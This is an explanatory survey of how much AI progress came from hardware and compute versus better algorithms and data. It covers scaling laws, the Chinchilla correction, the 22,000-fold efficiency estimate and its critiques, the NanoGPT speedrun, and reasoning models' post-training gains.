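Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that lost the hardware lottery for decades. A network's arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, which a machine can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. Ordinary processors mostly do one calculation after another, and each number has to pass through a narrow channel between processor and memory. Graphics processors happen to be good at doing many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network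 that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

The available computing tools suited expert systems better than neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, and the field's main languages, Lisp and Prolog, were well suited to logical rules. Researchers who wanted to build neural networks had to write most of the software themselves. Several of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s were also better suited to logic programming. Hooker thinks the symbolic approach stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted these tools well.

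This supports the view that a lack of computing power held neural networks back, but Hooker probably overstates how complete the methods were. Hooker writes that most of the necessary algorithms had existed for decades and that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with many layers. Vanishing error signals were a separate obstacle, which faster hardware could overcome in networks with five hidden layers but not in those with fifty.

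Hooker's argument also makes it harder to conclude that the methods that won were the best ones. Capsule networks, which were designed to fix some weaknesses of convolution, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that companies now build for standard networks. Capsule networks may be a worse idea, but finding out would require developing hardware for them, and Hooker estimates that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop. If other methods would have done as well on other chips, deep learning's success is stronger evidence that it suits today's hardware than that it is a better idea.

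### The scaling law of 2020

The compute case gained its most precise evidence from a team at OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models that ranged from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one). For models of the best size for their compute, the loss followed the formula

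*L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050

where *C* is the training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The formula gives a loss of 2.66 with one petaflop-day of compute and 2.37 with ten. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A model trained with one petaflop-day typically assigns the correct next token a probability of 7 percent, and a model trained with ten assigns it 9 percent. These returns are small, and halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. But the returns were regular across eight orders of magnitude.

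The network's shape seemed to matter little. When Kaplan and colleagues changed it but kept the number of weights fixed, the loss moved by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of one with 48 narrower layers. A laboratory deciding how to spend its money could therefore expect a predictable improvement from a larger run, but perhaps none from redesigning the network. Under their formula, most of any new compute should go into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, the best model would have 5.4 times as many weights and train on only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the development of very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, recommending more text.

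The finding about shape is weaker than it sounds, because compute lowers the loss so slowly that a 3 percent reduction takes about 1.8 times as much compute (1.03²⁰). If a laboratory finds several roughly twofold savings of this kind that work together, their effects multiply.

The scaling law describes the return on compute for one method. The models behind it were all Transformers, a network design Google researchers introduced in 2017, and nearly all were trained with the Adam optimizer. An experiment that holds the method fixed cannot measure how much the method contributed. Perceptrons might also have had a scaling law, but with a slope so shallow that no amount of compute would have made them useful. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants depend on how the text is divided into tokens, and that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence*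 (2026) adds that the slope differs between settings, so the law describes measurements in a particular setting and should not be treated as a universal theorem.

### Old and new methods in other fields

Programs that don't learn allow a cleaner test, because old and new versions still run. The SAT experiment of Fichte and colleagues was also a contest between two teams, with three recent solvers on the 1999 computer and three old ones on the 2019 computer. They solved these numbers of the 200 problems:

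| | New solvers, old computer | Old solvers, new computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver | 106 | 93 |
| Average | 94 | 80 |
| Worst solver | 77 | 71 |
| Solved by at least one of the three | 124 | 124 |

The new methods did slightly better individually, and the last row is a tie. A smaller comparison in the same study bears more directly on whether old methods needed only faster machines. It used solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to implement methods from several periods, in a uniform style and without hardware-specific tricks. One uses a method from 1962, which guesses a value for a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Another uses a method from the 1990s, which also finds the cause of each contradiction and records it as a new rule, so that the search does not repeat the mistake.

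| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 method | 6 | 4 |
| 1962 method, after simplifying the problem | 4 | 45 |
| 1990s method | 31 | 98 |

The 1962 method gained nothing from twenty years of better hardware unless a separate program simplified the problems first. The 1990s method solved three times as many problems on the new machine as on the old one.

However, the contest measured only a modest improvement in hardware. The newer processor's clock ran about six times as fast, and because the old computer could do little in parallel, Fichte and colleagues admitted only solvers that work one step at a time. Neural networks, by contrast, gained most of their speed from parallel work. The winner of a 2019 solver competition also did worst of the new solvers on the old machine, perhaps because its developers had tuned it for modern processors. If so, the results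 understate what that solver's method can do and don't fully separate the effects of hardware and software.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. For each family, they calculated how much the number of steps had fallen since the first algorithm, and compared the yearly rate of improvement with that of processors.

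The answer depends on the size of the problem. Suppose one method of sorting *n* items takes *n*² steps and a better one takes *n* × log₂ *n*. For a thousand items the better method saves a factor of 100, and for a million items a factor of 50,000. Hence the share of families that improved faster than hardware rises with size:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
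|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the average. Nearly half of the algorithm families barely improved, in some cases because the first good algorithm was already the best possible. Another 14 percent improved more than tenfold a year, mostly because a method whose number of steps multiplies with each added item gave way to one whose steps grow far more slowly. No realistic increase in hardware could have had the same effect. Because of this variation, single examples, including the six fields in Grace's study, are a poor guide to algorithmic progress in general.

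It is doubtful that the survey applies to AI. Sherry and Thompson counted only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and judged them by their worst case. Training a neural network comes with no such guarantee, and researchers judge it by how well it usually works. Sherry and Thompson also measured hardware with a benchmark of ordinary processors up to 2017. By then, the compute that laboratories were using for neural networks was growing far faster than those processors were improving.

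## Language models since 2012

Some researchers have estimated how much of the progress in language models came from better methods by fitting formulas to published results, and others by training old and new designs side by side. The biggest design change in this period was the switch from the LSTM, the leading type of network for text in the mid-2010s, to the Transformer.

### The LSTM

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates after every word. Each number *c* in the memory changes as follows:

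new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × *g*

Here *g* is the new information. The gates *f* and *i* are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old number stays and how much of the new information enters. A third gate sets how much of the memory goes into predicting the next word. The network calculates the gates from the current word and its previous output, using trained weights, so training determines what it keeps. The original 1997 design lacked *f*, which Schmidhuber's laboratory added around 2000.

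To predict "are" instead of "is" in the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing," the network needs to have stored that the subject is plural. If one memory number becomes 1 at "keys", and *f* is 0.98 and *i* is 0 for each later word, the number is still 0.92 after "to the old cabinet" and would be 0.36 after 50 words. The error signal shrinks by the same factors on its way back, so about a third of it remains after 50 steps. In a chain of 50 sigmoid units with weights of 1, at most 10⁻³⁰ of it would remain.

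The LSTM still had two weaknesses. Its memory had a fixed size, so a long text had to fit into the same number of values as a short one. Each update also depended on the result of the previous one, so the network could not process the tenth word until it had finished the ninth.

### The Transformer

A Transformer has no running memory. When it processes a word, it can draw directly on every other word in the text, or, if its task is to predict the next word, on every earlier one. Trained weights turn each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares the word's query with the keys of all the available words, and the better a key matches, the more of that word's value it mixes in. This operation is attention, and its formula covers all the words at once:

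attention = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

The rows of *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. *QK*ᵀ contains a match score for every pair of query and key, calculated by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. For each query, softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, giving shares that add up to 1.

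Suppose the network is processing "bank" in the phrase "the river bank", and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). With invented keys and values, the calculation runs like this:

| Word | Key | Match | Match divided by √4 | Exponential | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9% | (0, 0) |
| river | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | (0, 10) |

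The result is (6.7, 2.4), which comes mostly from "river". Later layers can use it to tell that "bank" here means a riverbank and not a financial institution. Without the division by √*d*, "river" would get 87 percent of the weight even in this small example. Real keys often have 64 or 128 entries, so without the division their match scores could be so large that one word would get nearly all the weight and the gradients needed for training would vanish.

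A full Transformer makes several such comparisons in each layer, then passes each word through an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Residual connections and normalization surround both steps. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the network also needs information about each word's position. Translation researchers had added attention to recurrent networks in 2014, and in 2017 the Google team showed with the Transformer that the recurrent part was unnecessary.

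Dropping recurrence suited graphics processors well. To train on a 1,000-word text, an LSTM layer has to take 1,000 steps one after another. A Transformer layer compares about 500,000 pairs of words, but no comparison depends on another, so the chip can do them together as one large matrix multiplication. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. The advantage also applies mainly to training, because a Transformer still writes one word at a time.

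Comparisons in FLOP don't capture this advantage because they count operations, not the time a chip needs to perform them. Ho and colleagues therefore suspect that they underestimated the Transformer's benefit. If the Transformer made it practical to use far more compute, some of the progress statistically attributed to compute also depended on the Transformer's design.

### The Chinchilla correction

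The scaling law of 2020 came with the advice to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute pays for about 3.2 times as much of each. They fitted this formula to the loss:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that remains because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little text.

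GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula, its limited size added 0.06 to its loss and its limited text added 0.25. A model with 15 billion weights trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute. DeepMind tested this approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

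According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the 2020 advice was wrong because the experiments were small, did not count all of the weights and used a warm-up phase of fixed length. Correcting it required no new network or training algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the correction saves a laboratory that had followed the old advice exactly. By this formula, the saving grows with scale, from a factor of 1.07 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. It is unclear how many laboratories followed the old advice.

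### An estimate of 22,000

Ho and colleagues tried to measure the combined effect of all improvements in pretraining. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. Each result measures how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection used for the same purpose. For 231 models they also had the publication date, the number of weights and the amount of training text.

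They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the passing years stand for better methods, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for image recognition. Each year has the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in weights and text:

*L* = *A*/(*N* × *e*^*at*)^α + *B*/(*D* × *e*^*bt*)^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which methods improve. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants by how well each predicted models left out of the fit.

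In the variant Ho and colleagues prefer, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Their work is the source of the widely cited figure that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient. They calculated this gain for 2014 to 2023, though later authors usually date it to 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.

Small differences in the rate greatly change the total gain. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while the two ends of the interval give 190-fold and 17-million-fold. Ho and colleagues call the calculation naive and point out that their data contain no directly observed gain as large as 10,000-fold.

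They estimate that compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. In doublings, methods then supplied 42 percent of the combined growth and compute 58 percent. Applying the Shapley rule to the predicted scores of particular models gives methods less:

| From | To | Larger models and more text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
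| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

As in image recognition, methods account for a smaller share of progress in later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no sign that methods improved more slowly after 2018, so they think the most likely reason is that spending on compute rose faster than before. They estimate that the Transformer alone brought a roughly sevenfold gain, with an interval of 3 to 46, which would equal nearly two years of ordinary progress.

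### Whitfill's objection

The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that their methods differ, and that laboratories choose how much compute and text to use partly based on how good their methods are. Suppose one company has better methods than its rival and can therefore lead the market with less text. Its model does just as well as the rival's despite using less text, so extra text looks almost useless in the data. The formula would then underestimate the benefit of text and attribute too much of the progress to the passage of time.

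The fitted exponents suggest that something like this happened. In experiments that hold methods fixed, β is about 0.37, so doubling the text cuts the text term of the loss by 23 percent. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, β is about 0.04, so doubling cuts the term by only 3 percent. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, and Whitfill calculates that this estimate could be about nine times too high.

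This correction applies to the yearly growth rate, and a rate one-ninth as high would reduce the total gain from 22,000 to only about 3, not to 2,400. Few people believe that the gain was so small, and Whitfill presents the ninefold figure as a first pass. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also run the other way, because the companies with the best methods may also have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year is estimated as 93 percent when better methods go with less text, and as 16.5 percent when they go with more. Experiments avoid the problem because the researchers choose the method and the compute independently.

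### Training the old designs again

Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, adjusting the step size separately for each design. They also built a "Retro" Transformer in which they undid four changes made since 2017. Tests of single components on a small Transformer gave modest gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
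| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word positions (rotary) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for the step size | less than 1.05 |

All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a gain of 7.9, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7. The separate gains from the four changes since 2017 multiply to 3.55, but the Modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed. The figures depend on the method of comparison. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7 for the four changes and 5.9 for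 all the changes.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from every loss, treating this as the part no model can avoid. Ten times the compute cut the remaining loss by 19 percent for the Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. By contrast, the Modern and Retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, as did Transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Of the changes they tested, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer clearly gave a gain that grew with scale.

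They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale the total gain over the LSTM is 3,360. Since the parts multiply, their shares have to come from logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

| Source | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
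| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88 percent. Most of the "other changes" comes from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took its factor of about 2 from other studies.

The conclusion's main weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights, and the 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM runs. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent either way, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Another way of making the same change gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a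 better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Epoch AI's review of the subject, gave a different figure, a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP.

The evidence that the gap widened is stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported a similar pattern from a literature survey and tests on a model with 165 million weights. Three small improvements gave a combined gain of 3.5, while published estimates for the Transformer at large scale ranged from 10 to 50.

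If this is right, credit for much of the progress cannot be divided between methods and compute, even in principle. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods of the period together improve efficiency about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years. At 10²² FLOP, they estimate that the same methods improve it by a factor of thousands. The Transformer had to be invented, but most of its benefit appeared only as training compute grew. Measured against the LSTM, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year, even though their design stays the same.

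### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues held the training text fixed in their experiments, and 22,000 is 6.5 times their total. Some of the difference may come from better text. In the essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data explains most of what others call algorithmic progress, at least in recent years.

Millidge's main example compares two open models. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, but it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic text (text written by other models), much of it mathematics, code and questions resembling those in benchmark tests. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other specialists to write questions and example answers. Two firms that sell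 such work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Millidge likens this to the era of expert systems, except that the specialists now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, shows how much the source of the training data can matter. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40 percent fewer weights and took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. But that 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, which DistilBERT depended on. The same problem arises when a model is trained on synthetic text from a larger one. Both techniques save compute only in reaching a level of performance that some model has already reached.

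Millidge admits to offering no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. In September 2026, Patel and Han published a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model that represented the state of the art in public methods in 2025. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained filter selected from a much larger part of the web.

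Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. Patel and Han concluded that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Their compute figures fit this conclusion less well. The separate gains multiply to 44, but changing both recipe and data together improved efficiency by a factor of only about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year. The improvements seem to overlap, as they did in the tests by Gundlach and colleagues.

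The experiment starts in 2019, when Transformers were already standard, so it does not measure the effect of the largest architectural change of the period. Patel and Han scored their models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. Filters that favor educational pages may help with such questions more than with other tasks. Patel and Han warn that small models probably benefit most from careful selection of training text, and that much architecture research is meant to keep very large training runs from failing, which saves nothing in a small run. They did not test synthetic text.

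In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach partly disagrees with the data argument. Later reproductions of GPT-2 matched the original on a test of common sense with perhaps a third to a tenth as many training tokens. But OpenAI had apparently trained the original on its small dataset about ten times over, while the reproductions used fresh text throughout. Gundlach guesses that the quality of the text accounted for only a factor of 2 to 4, and that the rest came from using more text and using it better. He finds the case for data more convincing for specialized tests, such as those in advanced mathematics.

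### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, shows how much better methods can speed up training when the data, hardware and target stay the same. Contestants use eight H100 graphics processors to train a language model on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and the fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen pages wins. This is about the level of the smallest GPT-2, which had 124 million weights. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, the starting time was 45 minutes, and 82 successive records had cut it to less than two minutes by April 2026. That is a 33-fold improvement, with an average gain of about 4 percent per record.

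Many of the changes are small and specific. For example, FineWeb contains documents of up to 70,000 tokens, so a single document could make up about a quarter of the 262,144 tokens in one training step. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how contestants limited each document to 2,048 tokens. Every step then draws on at least 128 documents, which makes the corrections less erratic.

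Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the improvement came from needing fewer operations, and only a factor of about 1.1 from running them faster. Although the contest was about time, the starting program was already well optimized, which left little to gain from faster code.

The 33-fold gain took less than two years, which is faster than most estimates for the field. But much of it came from catching up. METR sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from:

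| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6× |

Training time fell by 57 percent from January 2025, when more of the ideas were original, to April 2026. The contest's best-known invention is the optimizer Muon.

The contest also provides rare evidence of how much money and work it takes to invent such methods. METR interviewed two people who had together set 25 of the records. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR roughly estimates that each 1 percent of speedup took 16 hours of work, not counting the research that the contestants borrowed from.

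These results support the view that many small inventions can add up to a large saving without better data or chips. Their implications for the largest models are less clear, because contestants tune their programs to one target and one size of network, and the contest's founder expects some of the tricks not to work at larger scales. None of the records clearly shows the kind of growing benefit that Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Counting from the original GPT-2, Gundlach puts the saving in operations at 1.61-fold a year, close to the 1.58-fold a year that his team's study implies for models of this size.

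Better hardware, methods and data have together cut the cost of reproducing the full GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training it cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that a model with a higher test score now costs about $73, a 600-fold reduction. By Gundlach's figures, the price of an operation fell about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. That leaves a factor of roughly 55 for better methods, software and data, or a little over 60 percent of the reduction on a logarithmic scale.

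### How fast methods improve

In Epoch AI's review of the research, estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. The central estimates of the main studies lie between about 3-fold and 20-fold. All of them combine the effects of algorithms and data.

The range is wide mainly because usable data is scarce. These studies can include a model only if researchers know its release date, its training compute and its score on a test that has been in use for years. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the top of most tests. Some studies track how the least compute needed to reach a chosen level of performance falls over time, which can leave them with a handful of models. GPT-5, for instance, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in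 a month, which would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Studies that fit a formula to many models use more of the data but depend on doubtful assumptions, such as that every laboratory's methods are equally good or that gains do not vary with scale. Distilled models make progress look faster if a study doesn't count the compute used to train the larger models they learned from. Models trained with particular tests in mind also make progress look faster.

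The review's author, who also worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, guesses that the rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2-fold and 50-fold. He finds this hard to reconcile with the fairly similar designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years later, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more skeptical and credits better learning algorithms with the Transformer plus perhaps another 10-fold gain since 2018. Better data and scale-dependent gains could explain part of the difference between these views. The guess of 10-fold a year also includes training after pretraining, where nobody has been able to measure a trend because companies publish so few compute figures.

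## Reasoning models and the laboratories' own records

Nearly all measurements of progress in language models concern pretraining. Since late 2024, laboratories have gained much of their models' ability in a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers were right. The resulting "reasoning models" write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal records that help separate the two stages.

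### Rewarding right answers

The later stage uses reinforcement learning, the kind of trial and error that improved AlphaGo's policy network when it played against itself. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. It writes several attempts, and the checker marks each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version, the training algorithm then subtracts the average mark from each attempt's mark. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt counts as +0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. Gradient descent makes the tokens of the right attempts slightly more likely and those of the wrong attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

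Nobody has to write a sample solution, but the model must already succeed occasionally. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every mark equals the average and the weights don't change. A model that solves a problem one time in four produces a useful mix of right and wrong answers in about 90 percent of such groups, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand does so in less than 1 percent. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. With a hard mathematics problem, every attempt can fail, so reinforcement learning on language models depends heavily on pretraining. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as one of several ways to draw out abilities that a model acquired in pretraining.

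The method works best where answers are easy to check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2025. The best score on a set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 75 to 85 percent over the same period. These gains came largely without larger training runs.

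### Compute spent on the answer

A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate results removes this limit, because the network can read them and continue from there. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add the two. The advantage is the same as in Rosenblatt's example of adding a million digits one at a time.

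A reasoning model's working uses compute that doesn't count as training compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer and 10¹⁶ FLOP with 50,000 tokens of working. Ten billion answers with that much working would take 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as a very large training run. If researchers calculate a compute-equivalent gain from training compute alone, they credit better methods with an improvement that came partly from using a hundred times as much compute per answer.

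The statistics cannot yet separate these causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index, which combines many tests into one scale, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That date is five months before the release of o1-preview, so it only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure used a coding test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suspects that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

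Some of the speed-up may have been a one-time gain. A laboratory that spends 1 percent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining can increase its reinforcement learning spending a hundredfold while only doubling its total budget. After that, reinforcement learning spending can grow no faster than the total budget unless pretraining shrinks. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this catch-up was nearly complete with Grok 4, and that it would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. Spending on generating answers could also reach a limit, but Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this spending does not explain most of the recent gains.

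### Same loss, different scores

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining losses and compared loss with ability. The measure of ability was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. For orientation, Epoch AI puts GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 129 on the original index, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

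| Model | Trained for long reasoning? | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | yes | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well after pretraining, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o1 but scores 5.5 points lower. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have almost the same loss as one another, while their scores rise from 130 to 133 and then 140.

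Pretraining loss does not reflect these gains because laboratories measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also measures how well a model predicts each token of a fixed text without writing out intermediate steps, so the ability to check and correct a calculation hardly affects it.

Pretraining still contributed, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by ten points without any training in long reasoning. But the comparison lacks a fourth model that combines GPT-4.5's pretraining with o1's reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the two gains add up, overlap or reinforce each other. The same difficulty arises in comparing old and new methods on old and new computers. The scores are also not adjusted for the extra compute o1 uses per answer.

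Pretraining can also improve without lowering the loss. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, OpenAI built GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. If a cheaper model matches its predecessor's loss, methods have improved.

### OpenAI's loss record

Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who a few weeks earlier had published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics that OpenAI had been using as tests. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively, for the right token.

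Most of the decline is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

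The 2020 scaling law implies that lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes roughly 30 times as much compute, or methods that save as much. The training compute of leading models has been growing fivefold a year, which is only 3.3-fold in nine months. The factor of 30 could be far off, because the slope for OpenAI's code may differ from the slope for the web text used in 2020. Also, no one knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach on this code, and each further reduction takes more compute as the loss approaches that minimum.

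Pachocki argues that reductions in this loss largely account for the new abilities that appeared along the way, and he expects more of them at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link is so direct, since lower loss and better mathematics could be correlated simply because everything improves over time. He also points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training, with GPT-4.5 the main exception.

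### Why the loss fell faster

OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and "in a smaller part" to automation. It adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

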